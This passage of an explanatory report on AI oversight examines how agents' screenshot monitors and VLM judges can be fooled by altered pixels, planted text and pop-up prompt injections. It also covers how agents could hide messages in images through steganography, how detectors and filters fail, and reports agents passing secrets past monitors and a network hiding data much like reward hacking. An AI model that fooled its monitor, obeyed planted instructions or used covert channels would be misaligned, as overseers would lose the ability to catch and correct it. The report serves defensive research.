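All the scores in the table come from white-box attacks, in which the researchers had the judge's parameters. The attacks also transferred well between models in the same family. Pictures altered with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 raised the "Yes" score of the 13-billion version from 67.4 to 80.8. Two specialised safety judges were also vulnerable to pictures made with the open VLMs that their developers had trained further to build them. One judge's average rose from 26.5 to 60.7 and the other's from 34.8 to 61.7. A company that builds its monitor this way may therefore leave attackers with a very good surrogate, even if it keeps the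 finished monitor secret.

Pictures made with Qwen2.5-VL had little effect on GPT-5, a leading commercial model. They raised the average score it gave by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.02 points out of 100 under three sets of instructions. Changes that small would hardly ever alter a verdict, although Wang, Pang and colleagues describe the result as robust transfer. GPT-5 had given the original pictures between 78 and 84 points, so there was room for a larger rise.

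This doesn't settle whether commercial judges are safe from altered pixels. Jia and colleagues used five surrogates and twice the budget and changed GPT-5.5's descriptions on about 70% of pairs, but they never asked a model to judge anything. An obvious next experiment, which neither study ran, would be to give images like theirs to a commercial model acting as a judge.

### Words as evidence and words as instructions

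Wang, Pang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, laying the description over the picture as translucent text. A judge checking for a red bicycle, for example, would see those words printed across the image. With LLaVA-1.5, this raised the "Yes" score from 63.0 to 70.9. The effect was at most about one point with Qwen2.5-VL and with every other method of judging the match. The researchers' attention maps still show Qwen2.5-VL's attention shifting towards the overlaid text.

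The overlay's text agreed with the claim under review but contained no instructions to the judge. The weaker judge seems to have treated the text as evidence that the claim was true. An agent could do something similar with a chart title that states a result the bars don't support, or with altered status badges like those some agents produced in WeaveBench.

A visual prompt injection puts an instruction in the picture. It can work because a VLM processes the picture together with the instructions it was given, and has learned both to read text in images and to follow directions. Unless its developers have trained it to keep the two apart, the VLM has to infer from context that its instructions and a sentence in a pop-up advert come from different sources, and it can get this wrong.

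In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that a person would normally ignore. The agents ran on five VLMs from 2024 and attempted 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Whenever the screen had enough space, the researchers added a pop-up with a short phrase to attract attention and a request to click. On average, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The share of tasks they completed fell by 47%.

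Those figures are for an attacker who knows what the user asked for, which an advertiser wouldn't. The phrase in the pop-up was a summary of that request. When the researchers replaced the summary with a guess based on the rest of the screen, the click rate fell.

| Agent and tasks | Phrase based on the real request | Phrase based on a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, screenshot only | 93.3% | 53.9% |
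| Desktop tasks, numbered screenshot and text list of screen items | 91.8% | 34.4% |
| Web tasks, numbered screenshot and text list of screen items | 62.1% | 8.0% |

The agents were much more likely to click a pop-up if it seemed to be part of their task. A monitored agent would have an advantage over an advertiser, because it already knows the task and could probably guess what the monitor is checking.

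Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, tested whether agents would attempt harmful tasks planted in websites and messages. They built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger, and planted instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages, where an outsider could realistically put them. Across 306 test cases, the instructions told agents to do things like copy private files to an outsider or delete them. Three language models judged from the record of each run whether the agent had attempted the planted task, and their majority verdict agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

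The table covers four of the eight agents and gives the share of cases in which each one attempted the planted task. The browser agents could only use websites, while the computer-use agents controlled a whole machine.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, browser | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 42% |
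| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | 48% | 59% | 19% | 59% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | 6% | 18% | 1% | 54% | 46% |

The browser agents could also read the planted text in the page's HTML, so their rates don't measure a purely visual weakness. DeepSeek-V3, another of the browser agents, takes no images, yet it attempted every planted task on the first three sites. The computer-use agents worked from screenshots, so their rates better show the effect of text in a picture. They also had some protection that the browser agents lacked, because Anthropic had trained the models against prompt injection and added a separate defence to the agent software.

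How often the models recognised an attack depended heavily on where the text appeared. Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified the planted instruction as an attack in about two-thirds of cases on Booking.com and BBC News, where it appeared in a pop-up. In email, where a request to send a file looks much like ordinary work, both Claude models identified the attack in fewer than 16% of cases.

In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more seems like part of the job.

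### What these results suggest about monitors

Both groups tested agents that take actions. A monitor only reads a screen and gives a verdict, which is more like summarising emails than replying to them. If that comparison holds, a monitor should be fairly unlikely to follow an instruction to copy a file, and it may not have the tools to do so. But text about the verdict would be closely related to the monitor's task, and the experiments with agents suggest that related text is the most persuasive.

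OpenAI's monitor for Operator provides some evidence that monitors can resist planted instructions. It caught nearly every injection attempt from testing sessions, so it must have read a good deal of hostile text without obeying it. A model that is looking for planted instructions should be less likely to follow them. But the attempts were aimed at the agent, and OpenAI's figures don't show how the monitor would respond to text aimed at the monitor itself.

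Both agent studies suggest that a simple warning in the prompt isn't a dependable fix. Zhang, Yu and Yang told agents to ignore pop-ups, which made almost no difference. Cao and colleagues added a warning about malicious instructions, which lowered the rates for some combinations of model and website and raised them for others. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had more time to train against such attacks.

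### What an agent would need

A monitored agent using these methods would start from a very different position from the researchers. To alter pixels, it would first need control over them, which it has in its own charts and image files but mostly lacks in a desktop screenshot. It could place an altered image on a web page or in a document, but it would then control only part of the screenshot.

It would also need a surrogate that resembles the monitor. If the monitor comes from an open family, the judge experiments suggest that a smaller relative could be enough. For closed models, the evidence is mixed, with a large effect on descriptions but almost none on GPT-5's scores as a judge. An agent that runs on the same closed model as its monitor would still need a surrogate, because running on a model doesn't give the agent access to the model's parameters.

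The calculations take time and suitable hardware. Cui and colleagues used 1,300 steps for an UltraBreak image and measured about 7.6 seconds per step on an Nvidia H100, a processor made for AI work. That comes to roughly 2.7 hours per image. An agent with an ordinary office desktop would have to rent or borrow a much more powerful machine, and the downloads and long computations would be easy to spot in any log it couldn't edit. A coding agent with access to a research cluster could more easily hide them among similar jobs.

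Finally, the agent would need to know how the picture reaches the monitor. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put altered image patches on web pages that computer-use agents would visit. They calculated each patch on the same open model it was meant to mislead, changing pixel values by up to about 32/255. In one test, the patch made the model produce the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts when it appeared exactly where it had been trained to work, but in none of 96 attempts across eight nearby positions.

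Even correctly placed patches often had no practical effect. Across 600 cases with five open models, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the agent software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute some of this drop to the way browsers displayed, cropped and compressed the page. A monitor's operator may also shrink each screenshot or skip most of them, and the agent may not know which. But a monitor has no actions to carry out, so an attacker only needs to change its answer.

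Readable text avoids most of these requirements. An agent that can type into a document can show text to the monitor without a surrogate model or special hardware, and the text survives moderate shrinking and compression as long as it remains legible. However, anyone who looks at the screenshot can also read the text, and it stays in the saved record as plain evidence of an attempt to influence the monitor. Text that only makes a false claim, such as a misleading chart title, would be harder to tell apart from an honest mistake.

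People designed every attack in these studies, and none of the studies reports an agent trying one on its monitor without being asked. None of the attacks targeted a model that was reviewing an agent's run from screenshots, and none of the studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A useful test would use recorded runs with known outcomes and change only the parts of each image that the agent could have controlled. The images would then go through the monitor's usual capture and resizing, and the test would count how many correct alarms the monitor no longer raised.

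## Messages hidden in images

Instead of misleading the monitor about a run, an agent can use steganography to slip a message past it to someone else.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard story for explaining steganography comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984), which was first presented in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

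Simmons's own solution, as he later recalled in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, was to hide the message in the extra bits that prove a letter is genuine, rather than in a picture. This made those bits less effective as proof.

When a model monitors an agent, the agent is the sender and the monitor is the warden. The recipient could be another agent that opens the same chart, a later run of the same agent, or a monitor that colludes with the agent, in which case the warden is whoever checks the monitor's verdicts.

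A hidden message doesn't change the monitor's verdict by itself, and it has no effect until a recipient extracts and acts on it. If an agent hides a sentence in an accurate chart of travel costs, any harm comes later, when another agent reads the sentence and does something it otherwise wouldn't have done.

Some wardens only read the letters, while active wardens also change them. During the Second World War, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied asking whether father was dead or deceased, so the exact word evidently mattered. A system that re-encodes every image before passing it on is an active warden. The next section covers how well re-encoding works.

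### How much a picture can hold

A simple way to hide data is to store one bit in each colour value by making the value odd or even. This changes a value by at most one step out of 255, compared with the 8 or 16 steps allowed in the attacks on vision models described earlier. For a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels:

- Colour values: 1,920 × 1,080 × 3, or 6,220,800.
- Hidden data at one bit each: 6,220,800 ÷ 8, or 777,600 bytes (about 778 kilobytes).

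An image with 6.2 million pixel values can hold roughly 130,000 words of plain English if each value stores one bit by being odd or even. An instruction of 100 characters needs only 800 bits, and so 800 values. About half of those would already be odd or even as required, so hiding the instruction would change about 400 values by one step each.

Lossy compression, such as JPEG, rounds off fine detail, which destroys most messages stored this simply. Shrinking the image usually destroys them too. But the message only has to survive in the copy that reaches the recipient. If a company shrinks a chart for its monitor but lets another agent open the original file, the shrinking doesn't stop the message.

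More elaborate methods use neural networks to hide and recover the data. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid pictures inside other pictures, uploaded ten of the combined images to each of three social networks and downloaded them again. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, which didn't compress the uploads further, but not on Facebook, which did. They also found that a sender who prepares for a known type of compression loses less of the hidden picture.

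Text is harder to hide reliably than a picture, because a few wrong bits can ruin a sentence but barely affect a photograph. Sun and colleagues tested five methods of hiding sentence-length text in photographs. The best method recovered 98% of the messages exactly from one collection and 92% from another. Two methods never recovered a complete message.

### What it means for a message to be undetectable

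Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a choice between two explanations for a picture: the sender is innocent, or the picture carries a message. How well the warden can choose depends on how much the two kinds of pictures differ statistically. Cachin measured this with the relative entropy

D(C‖S) = sum over all pictures x of C(x) × log₂[C(x) / S(x)],

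where C(x) is the probability that an innocent sender produces picture x, and S(x) is the probability that a sender with a message does. A method is ε-secure if D(C‖S) ≤ ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) If ε is zero, the two kinds of pictures have identical probabilities, and the method is perfectly secure. Looking at the picture then gives the warden no information about whether it carries a message.

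Cachin proved that when ε is above zero, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^−ε of the hidden messages. That is at least 93% of them when ε is 0.1 and half when ε is 1. When ε is 10, it is only 0.1%, so the limit gives the sender almost no protection.

Small differences add up over a picture. Suppose that in ordinary pictures, two neighbouring values in a plain area are both odd or both even 60% of the time, and that hiding an encrypted message reduces this to 50%. The relative entropy for one pair is

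0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.5), or about 0.029 bits.

A single pair tells the warden almost nothing about whether a picture hides a message. But among 1,000 independent pairs, about 600 match in an ordinary picture and about 500 match in one with a message. These counts typically vary by only about 16 by chance, so the warden can tell the two kinds of pictures apart with very few mistakes. A sender can reduce the risk of detection by using fewer pairs, but this makes the message shorter.

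Cachin's paper also includes the standard result that processing a picture can never increase the relative entropy. A monitor that receives a shrunken screenshot therefore has no more evidence of a hidden message than the original file contained, and usually much less. A program that searches for hidden messages should examine the original.

The definition is useful only if the warden's model of innocent behaviour is realistic. Cachin points out that a stream of perfectly encrypted bits counts as perfectly secure if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, but no real warden would let them do that. In another of his examples, Alice always sends a version of an image chosen at random from a set that look the same, whether or not she has a message, so the definition treats the randomness as innocent. An honest agent has no obvious reason to randomise the pixels of its charts, so a monitor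 could treat the randomisation itself as suspicious.

### How perfect security is possible

Altering a finished picture to hide a message risks leaving a trace. A sender who generates the picture from scratch can avoid this. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is possible.

An image generator makes many random choices as it draws. The sender encrypts the message with a secret key, which turns it into bits that look random to anyone without the key, and uses those bits to guide the generator's choices. If every picture still comes out with its usual probability, the warden can't tell pictures that carry messages from ordinary ones. The recipient can use the key to recover the message from the picture.

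The choices don't have to be evenly balanced. Suppose a generator draws a blue sky 70% of the time and a grey one 30% of the time, and the sender has one encrypted bit to send. For a 0, the generator always draws a blue sky. For a 1, it draws a blue sky 40% of the time and a grey one 60% of the time. Encrypted bits are 0 half the time, so the chance of a blue sky is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7,

exactly as before. A grey sky tells the recipient that the bit was a 1, but a blue sky only makes a 0 more likely. Each sky conveys about 0.4 bits on average, so a whole message has to be spread over many choices.

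A coupling is a rule that links bits to pictures in this way while both keep their usual probabilities. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a coupling. The couplings that convey the most information have the lowest joint entropy, which means they add as little further randomness as possible.

The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The sender and recipient must share a secret key in advance, over a channel that the warden can't read. They must also know the exact probabilities of the carrier, so being able to draw samples from a generator isn't enough. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes another method that works without knowing the probabilities, for simple sources in which each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. The warden must also not alter the picture on the way.

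Two copies of the same model could easily meet the second condition if they generate images with the same software. Sharing a secret key is harder, because anything both copies learned in training is also available to a monitor that runs on the same model.

In tests with text, speech and image generators, the method's output was statistically indistinguishable from ordinary output, up to the computer's rounding errors. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a screenshot. Fewer than one bit in a million came out wrong at the setting the researchers used, but *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) lists bit errors among the method's weaknesses, along with calculations too heavy for language models' large vocabularies.

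A perfectly secure message also can't contain more information than there is randomness in the carrier, so a chart is a poor place to hide one. Plotting software normally draws the same pixels every time from the same data and code, so a warden who has both can redraw the chart and compare. The agent can still choose the chart's design. If an honest agent would pick at random from 64 equally likely combinations of colours and layout, that choice could hide 6 bits, which is less than one character of ordinary text. A photograph-like image from an image generator can hide a much longer message.

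### What steganalysis detects

Steganalysis is the search for hidden messages, usually through the statistical traces they leave. A detector first filters out most of the visible content, because edges and objects vary far more than a hidden signal does, and then examines the faint noise that remains. In an ordinary photograph, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated in ways that depend on the camera and the software, and hiding a message tends to disturb those correlations. Some detectors use hand-designed statistics, while others are neural networks trained on pairs of pictures, one with a hidden message and one without.

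These detectors work very well on familiar material. Sun and colleagues tested eight of them against 12 hiding methods. They report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The two best detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, averaged above 0.98 at detecting hidden pictures and about 0.97 at detecting hidden text, where 1 is a perfect score. Flagging every image would score 0.67, because half of the test images carry a message. The two detectors took about 1.5 milliseconds per image, so a company could check every image its agents produce.

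An average F1 score of 0.97 is less reassuring when hidden messages are rare, because false alarms can then far outnumber real ones. A detector that finds 97% of messages and wrongly flags 3% of ordinary pictures has an F1 score of 0.97 on a test where half the pictures carry messages. If one picture in 10,000 carries a message, only about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms will be real.

Hiding one picture inside another of the same size leaves particularly strong traces because it stores so much data. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (Mallet, 2026) reports detecting several popular methods of this kind with over 99% accuracy, using an older detector built on hand-designed statistics. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a detector based on similar statistics averaged only 0.80 and 0.68 on hidden pictures from two collections. The studies covered different hiding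 methods and trained their detectors differently, so the gap may reflect the set-up more than how detectable the messages are.

### Why unfamiliar images weaken detection

A detector learns what ordinary noise looks like from its training pictures. Pictures from a different camera or editing program have different noise, and the detector can mistake that difference for a message or miss a real message. Researchers call this cover-source mismatch. The table shows how severe it can be in tests by Sun and colleagues. Each row compares a detector's score on familiar material with its score after one change.

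| What changed | Hidden data | Detector | Familiar | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the photographs | Pictures | StegNet | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Source of the photographs | Text | SiaStegNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Source of the photographs | Text, by another method | StegNet | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hiding method | Pictures | StegNet | 0.98 | 0.01 |

On a balanced test, a score of 0.03 means the detector found no more than about 3% of the messages. The third row shows that some hiding methods leave traces that carry over well to new photographs. A company can't count on this, because it doesn't choose which hiding method is used.

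*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch to how photographs are edited. Noise in neighbouring pixels starts out independent when a camera takes a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring noise more alike and sharpening has the opposite effect, so the same photograph can have quite different noise depending on how it was edited.

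The effect of this mismatch was measured on photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. The error rates in the table include both the errors that remain when the training pictures match and the extra errors the mismatch causes. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Camera | Matching training pictures | Mismatched pictures | Mismatched pictures, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
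| Sony SLT A37 | 1% | 38% | 8–10% |
| Nikon D40 | 3% | 33% | 9–12% |
| Canon PowerShot SX30 IS | 1% | 46% | 25–28% |

The last column shows the results with a remedy from Abecidan and colleagues. It uses 500 unlabelled pictures from the unfamiliar source to estimate how those pictures were processed, then processes the training pictures in the same way. The remedy removed most of the extra errors for two cameras but fewer than half for the third. These tests also favoured the detector, because the researchers assumed that the hiding method was known.

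Video has similar problems. In *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026), the accuracy of two earlier detectors varied widely when both the resolution and the hiding method changed, though a new detector performed better.

Screenshots and charts fall outside the training data of a detector trained on photographs, and none of these studies tested them. A company that monitors its own agents has an advantage over an investigator examining strangers' photographs, because it runs the capture program and can produce any number of screenshots without hidden messages for training. It could also check large plain areas directly, because a few values of 254 instead of 255 in a white background would be odd. But the company still wouldn't know which hiding method to train for.

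### A network that hid photographs in maps

Hidden messages can arise without anyone wanting to hide anything. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. They trained it on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, with two goals:

1. The maps should look like real maps, and the photographs like real photographs. Two further networks, called discriminators, learned to tell generated images from real ones and so enforced this.
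2. A photograph turned into a map and back should match the original. If F is the network that draws maps and G is the one that draws photographs, training reduced the difference between G(F(x)) and x, and did the same for maps.

The goals conflict because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many photographs with different trees and roof colours correspond to the same map. Yet the system restored details that it should have lost. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the second network put the dots back in the right places.

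The first network had stored the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, patterns appeared in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about 3 levels out of 256 to the map disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as badly as far stronger noise did. Smoother noise, spread over several pixels, had little effect. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

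In the prisoners' problem, the map network would be the sender, the photograph network the recipient, and the discriminator roughly the warden, since it checked whether the maps looked real. But nobody gave the networks a secret message or a goal of hiding one. Training rewarded accurate reconstructions and realistic maps, and a faint signal in the maps helped achieve both, which makes the behavior similar to reward hacking.

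The result doesn't directly apply to agents that click and type. The training program could calculate how each pixel of the map affected the restored photograph, and it adjusted both networks together. The network that restored the photograph became more sensitive to faint signals as training went on. Two agents that exchange charts through ordinary files aren't trained together in this way, so they would have to find a shared code by some other means. The risk is more immediate when developers train an image generator and an image reader jointly and reward them for passing information accurately.

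### Measuring a message by its effect

A perfectly secure message leaves no statistical trace, but it still has to be useful to its recipient. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a measure based on this idea. The measure compares two models that receive the same material. The Receiver may know the hidden code, while the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.

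Each model attempts a test task with and without the material, and the researchers record how much the material improves its score. The steganographic gap is

gap = (Receiver's improvement) − (Sentinel's improvement).

Suppose a chart raises the Receiver's success at a forbidden task from 25% to 75%, but raises the Sentinel's only from 25% to 30%. The gap is 50 − 5, or 45 percentage points. Dividing this by the Receiver's 50-point improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.9, so 90% of the chart's usefulness is available only to the Receiver.

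Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on written reasoning. In one experiment, they trained a model to track a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. Its notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap was 0.92 with a Sentinel that had never learned the code words, 0.29 with one that had learned half of them, and about zero with an identical copy of the model. Giving a Sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because it sometimes worked out the code.

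The measure is designed to exclude information that any capable reader could use. In another experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The Sentinel could use the tone just as well as the Receiver could, so there was no positive gap. A misleading chart title would also produce no positive gap, so a monitor would need another way to catch it.

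For this test to work, the auditor must be able to intercept the material and show it to both models, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effect soon enough to measure it. The auditor must also guess what the message is for. If a chart hides a password, for example, the auditor would find no gap with a test about travel expenses. The choice of Sentinel also matters. A weaker model may benefit more than the Receiver from perfectly readable help, which would make the gap negative.

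This approach should work for pictures in principle, because a company can show the same image file to two models. The company would have to give both models the real recipient's tools, such as the ability to run code on the file, and the Receiver would also need the real recipient's key or memory of earlier exchanges. However, a recipient that recognised the test could ignore the message until later. The wartime censor discovered the code only because the person who received the altered telegram asked about the change.

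### What language models can do

Nearly all the evidence on language models concerns messages hidden in text. Anwar and colleagues describe models' ability to hide messages as nascent. Tailor, Pan and colleagues give more detail in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026). They told three small commercial models to hide short messages in ordinary answers, gave them rules for doing so, and collected 7,200 texts.

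Reading the messages was a separate skill from writing them. On one set of 158 texts that each contained a recoverable message, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message, Gemini still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases, perhaps because it guessed the most likely word from partial evidence.

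Stronger models may need less help to communicate secretly. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents learned during a task to pass on a secret in ordinary-looking text with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They did so even though they were instructed not to disclose the secret and a monitor checked each message. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training with badly specified rewards led language models to develop hidden communication that survived paraphrasing.

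A developer with access to a model's internal activity may be able to detect what its output conceals. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), researchers trained five open models to hide 32-bit secrets, enough for four characters, in their answers. Measurements of the models' internal activity distinguished them from unmodified versions. A company can use this method on an open model it runs itself, but not on a closed model it rents from someone else.

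None of the studies closest to this question tested whether a language model can hide a message in a picture for another model to find. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), vision-language models invented private vocabularies for describing images to each other, but the descriptions were text. Sun and colleagues cite work in which human attackers hid harmful requests in innocent-looking images, and a language model recovered the requests and carried them out.

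An agent that can run code may need little skill to hide a message in an image, because programs for doing so are publicly available. The recipient would probably have to run code too, because a VLM that only looks at the image receives one visual token for hundreds of pixels, often after the image has been shrunk, and is unlikely to notice whether single colour values are odd or even. Both agents' logs would then contain commands that have little to do with drawing or reading a chart, and a monitor with access to those logs could find the commands even if it detected nothing in the image.

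## Filtering the image and hardening the monitor

A company can change every image slightly before any model reads it, which can disrupt altered pixels and hidden messages even if no one has detected them. It can also train the monitor to tolerate small changes, or run several monitors side by side.

### Filters against altered pixels

Filters are a defence against adversarial perturbations. Many perturbations rely on fine patterns, so removing fine detail may remove the attack and leave the picture recognisable. Three common filters work as follows:

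- JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily.
- Median filtering replaces each colour value with the middle one of the nine values in the 3-by-3 square around it, so isolated odd values disappear.
- Learned purification passes the picture through a neural network that has learned to turn attacked pictures back into clean ones.

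Jia and colleagues altered photographs so that commercial models described a different picture. They also tested this attack against six filters. The table shows average success rates across six models, each tested on 100 pairs of photographs. DISCO is a learned purifier, and ComDefend is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the picture.

| Filter | New attack | Strongest earlier attack |
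|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| Colour values rounded to 16 levels | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Smoothing that keeps edges (total variation) | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% |

Even the best filter left the new attack working on well over half of the pairs. The median filter stopped 45% of the earlier attack's successes but only 29% of the new one's, so a company that tested its filter on last year's attack would overrate it. (The absolute rates may be a little high. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, the new attack succeeded on 75.0% without a filter.)

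Rounding did little because its levels are 17 steps apart and the attack could change values by up to 16 steps. At that spacing, rounding removes some changes but enlarges others. If an attacker changes a value of 204 to 209, rounding restores it to 204. But if the attacker changes 200 to 195, rounding produces 187 instead of 204, so a 5-step change becomes a 17-step one.

These results come from an attack that wasn't tailored to any particular filter. An attacker who knows the filter can treat it as the first layer of the model, and look for an image that

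maximises L(f(T(x′)), y),

where T is the filter and the rest is as before: x′ is the altered image, f the model, y the correct answer and L the error. If the filter is random, the attacker can average over many random draws. This takes more computation, but nothing about it is new in principle. Preparing for changes can help even when the attacker doesn't know which filter to expect. When Jia and colleagues stopped varying brightness and colour balance while computing their images, success without a filter fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

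Adding random noise to a picture can still weaken an attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added noise to pictures before they reached LLaVA-1.5. A strong attack had reduced the model's performance to almost nothing, and the noise restored it to roughly the level of specially hardened models, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. The noise only slightly changed the model's internal representation of an ordinary picture, but it moved the representation of an attacked picture back towards that of the original. It did not protect against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Warning the model in its prompt that the picture might be altered helped only marginally.

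### What filtering costs in legible text

Jia and colleagues tested photographs with large subjects, but a screen monitor often has to read small text, which a 3-by-3 median filter can erase. A black stroke one pixel wide on a white background disappears because it fills only three of the nine pixels in a square, so the median is white. A straight stroke two pixels wide survives because it fills six of the nine. Text that is readable at full size may have one-pixel strokes after the screenshot is shrunk.

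Blur can also lead a model to read what it expects. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested 15 VLMs on reading text in scenes that suggested different wording. A moderate blur lowered accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, and every model replaced the real text with the expected text more often. With strong blur, four of the models did so in 43% to 61% of cases. If the task and the rest of the expenses sheet suggest that row 212 should contain 84, a monitor may read a blurred 34 as 84 and pass a mistake that it would have caught without the filter.

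The damage varies a lot between models. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested models on clean, computer-rendered text in the script used for Hindi, which is closer to a screenshot than to a street scene. Blur barely affected the Qwen models. On blurred text, DeepSeek-OCR, a specialised text reader, had a typical error rate of only 1.5%, but on about 2% of samples it got stuck in a loop and produced output up to 72 times the correct length. An average over a few test screenshots could easily miss this failure.

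Light compression seems much safer. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), which tests whether models recognise typographic features such as fonts, mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. Heavier degradation lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score, by 17.3 points for blur and 10.2 for JPEG compression. But light JPEG compression was also the least effective filter against Jia and colleagues' attack. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that even compression people hardly notice can change the ranking of closely matched models.

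Another risk is that learned filters may redraw text instead of blurring it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested compression programs that fill in missing detail with a generative model. These preserved the gist of a picture well in very small files but did poorly on text. A similarly built filter could give the monitor a sharp, plausible but wrong digit. Training an add-on for compressed images improved the VLMs' results by 10% to 30%, but it could only help them interpret what had survived compression.

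A filter can also shift a monitor's verdicts on pictures that no one has tampered with. When Wang and colleagues blurred such pictures in their study of VLM judges, Qwen2.5-VL's average scores fell by 1 to 12 points out of 100, depending on the judging method. A company that adds a filter therefore has to recalibrate its alarm threshold.

One way to keep the text is to show the monitor both the original and filtered images and have a person review any disagreement. This would catch attacks that the filter breaks, but not attacks that work on both images, because the monitor's two answers would agree. Jia and colleagues report success rates of 85.5% without a filter and 60.5% with the median filter. If they used the same 100 pairs throughout, at least 46% of the attacks worked on both images.

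### The active warden

The same kind of processing can disrupt messages hidden in images by steganography. An active warden decodes every image file, changes the pixels slightly, saves a new copy and passes on only that copy. Because this defence doesn't depend on detection, it may destroy even a message that no statistical test could find.

The simplest hidden messages are easy to destroy. If the sender stores one bit in each colour value by making it odd or even, the warden can set each value's last bit at random. This changes no value by more than one step, but it makes about half of the hidden bits wrong, so the recipient can only guess at the message.

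Weaker processing leaves room for a message. If the warden flips each hidden bit with probability p, a standard result in information theory gives the share of the original capacity that a sender can still use reliably:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The remaining capacity is zero at p = 0.5, but still about 12% of the original at p = 0.3. A full-screen screenshot that could hold 778 kilobytes would then hold about 92 kilobytes, or some 15,000 words. The sender has to add redundancy to use that capacity, but a short instruction leaves plenty of room for it.

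The warden also can't remove anything that honest readers need. A message hidden in the order of a chart's bars or in its colours survives re-encoding. A company could remove much of the agent's choice over such details by redrawing each chart from its data in a fixed style, though this wouldn't work for photographs. The warden has to re-encode every copy that another agent could open, including those in shared folders.

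### Training the monitor on attacked images

Adversarial training hardens the model against altered pixels and leaves the image alone. The developer takes a picture with a known answer, computes the perturbation that does the most damage within a set budget, and adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway. Over many pictures, training looks for parameters θ that

minimise the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε].

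The outer minimisation trains the model to resist the attack that the inner maximisation finds. Generating an attack for every training picture takes a lot of compute, so developers often apply this training only to the vision encoder, which turns image patches into visual tokens.

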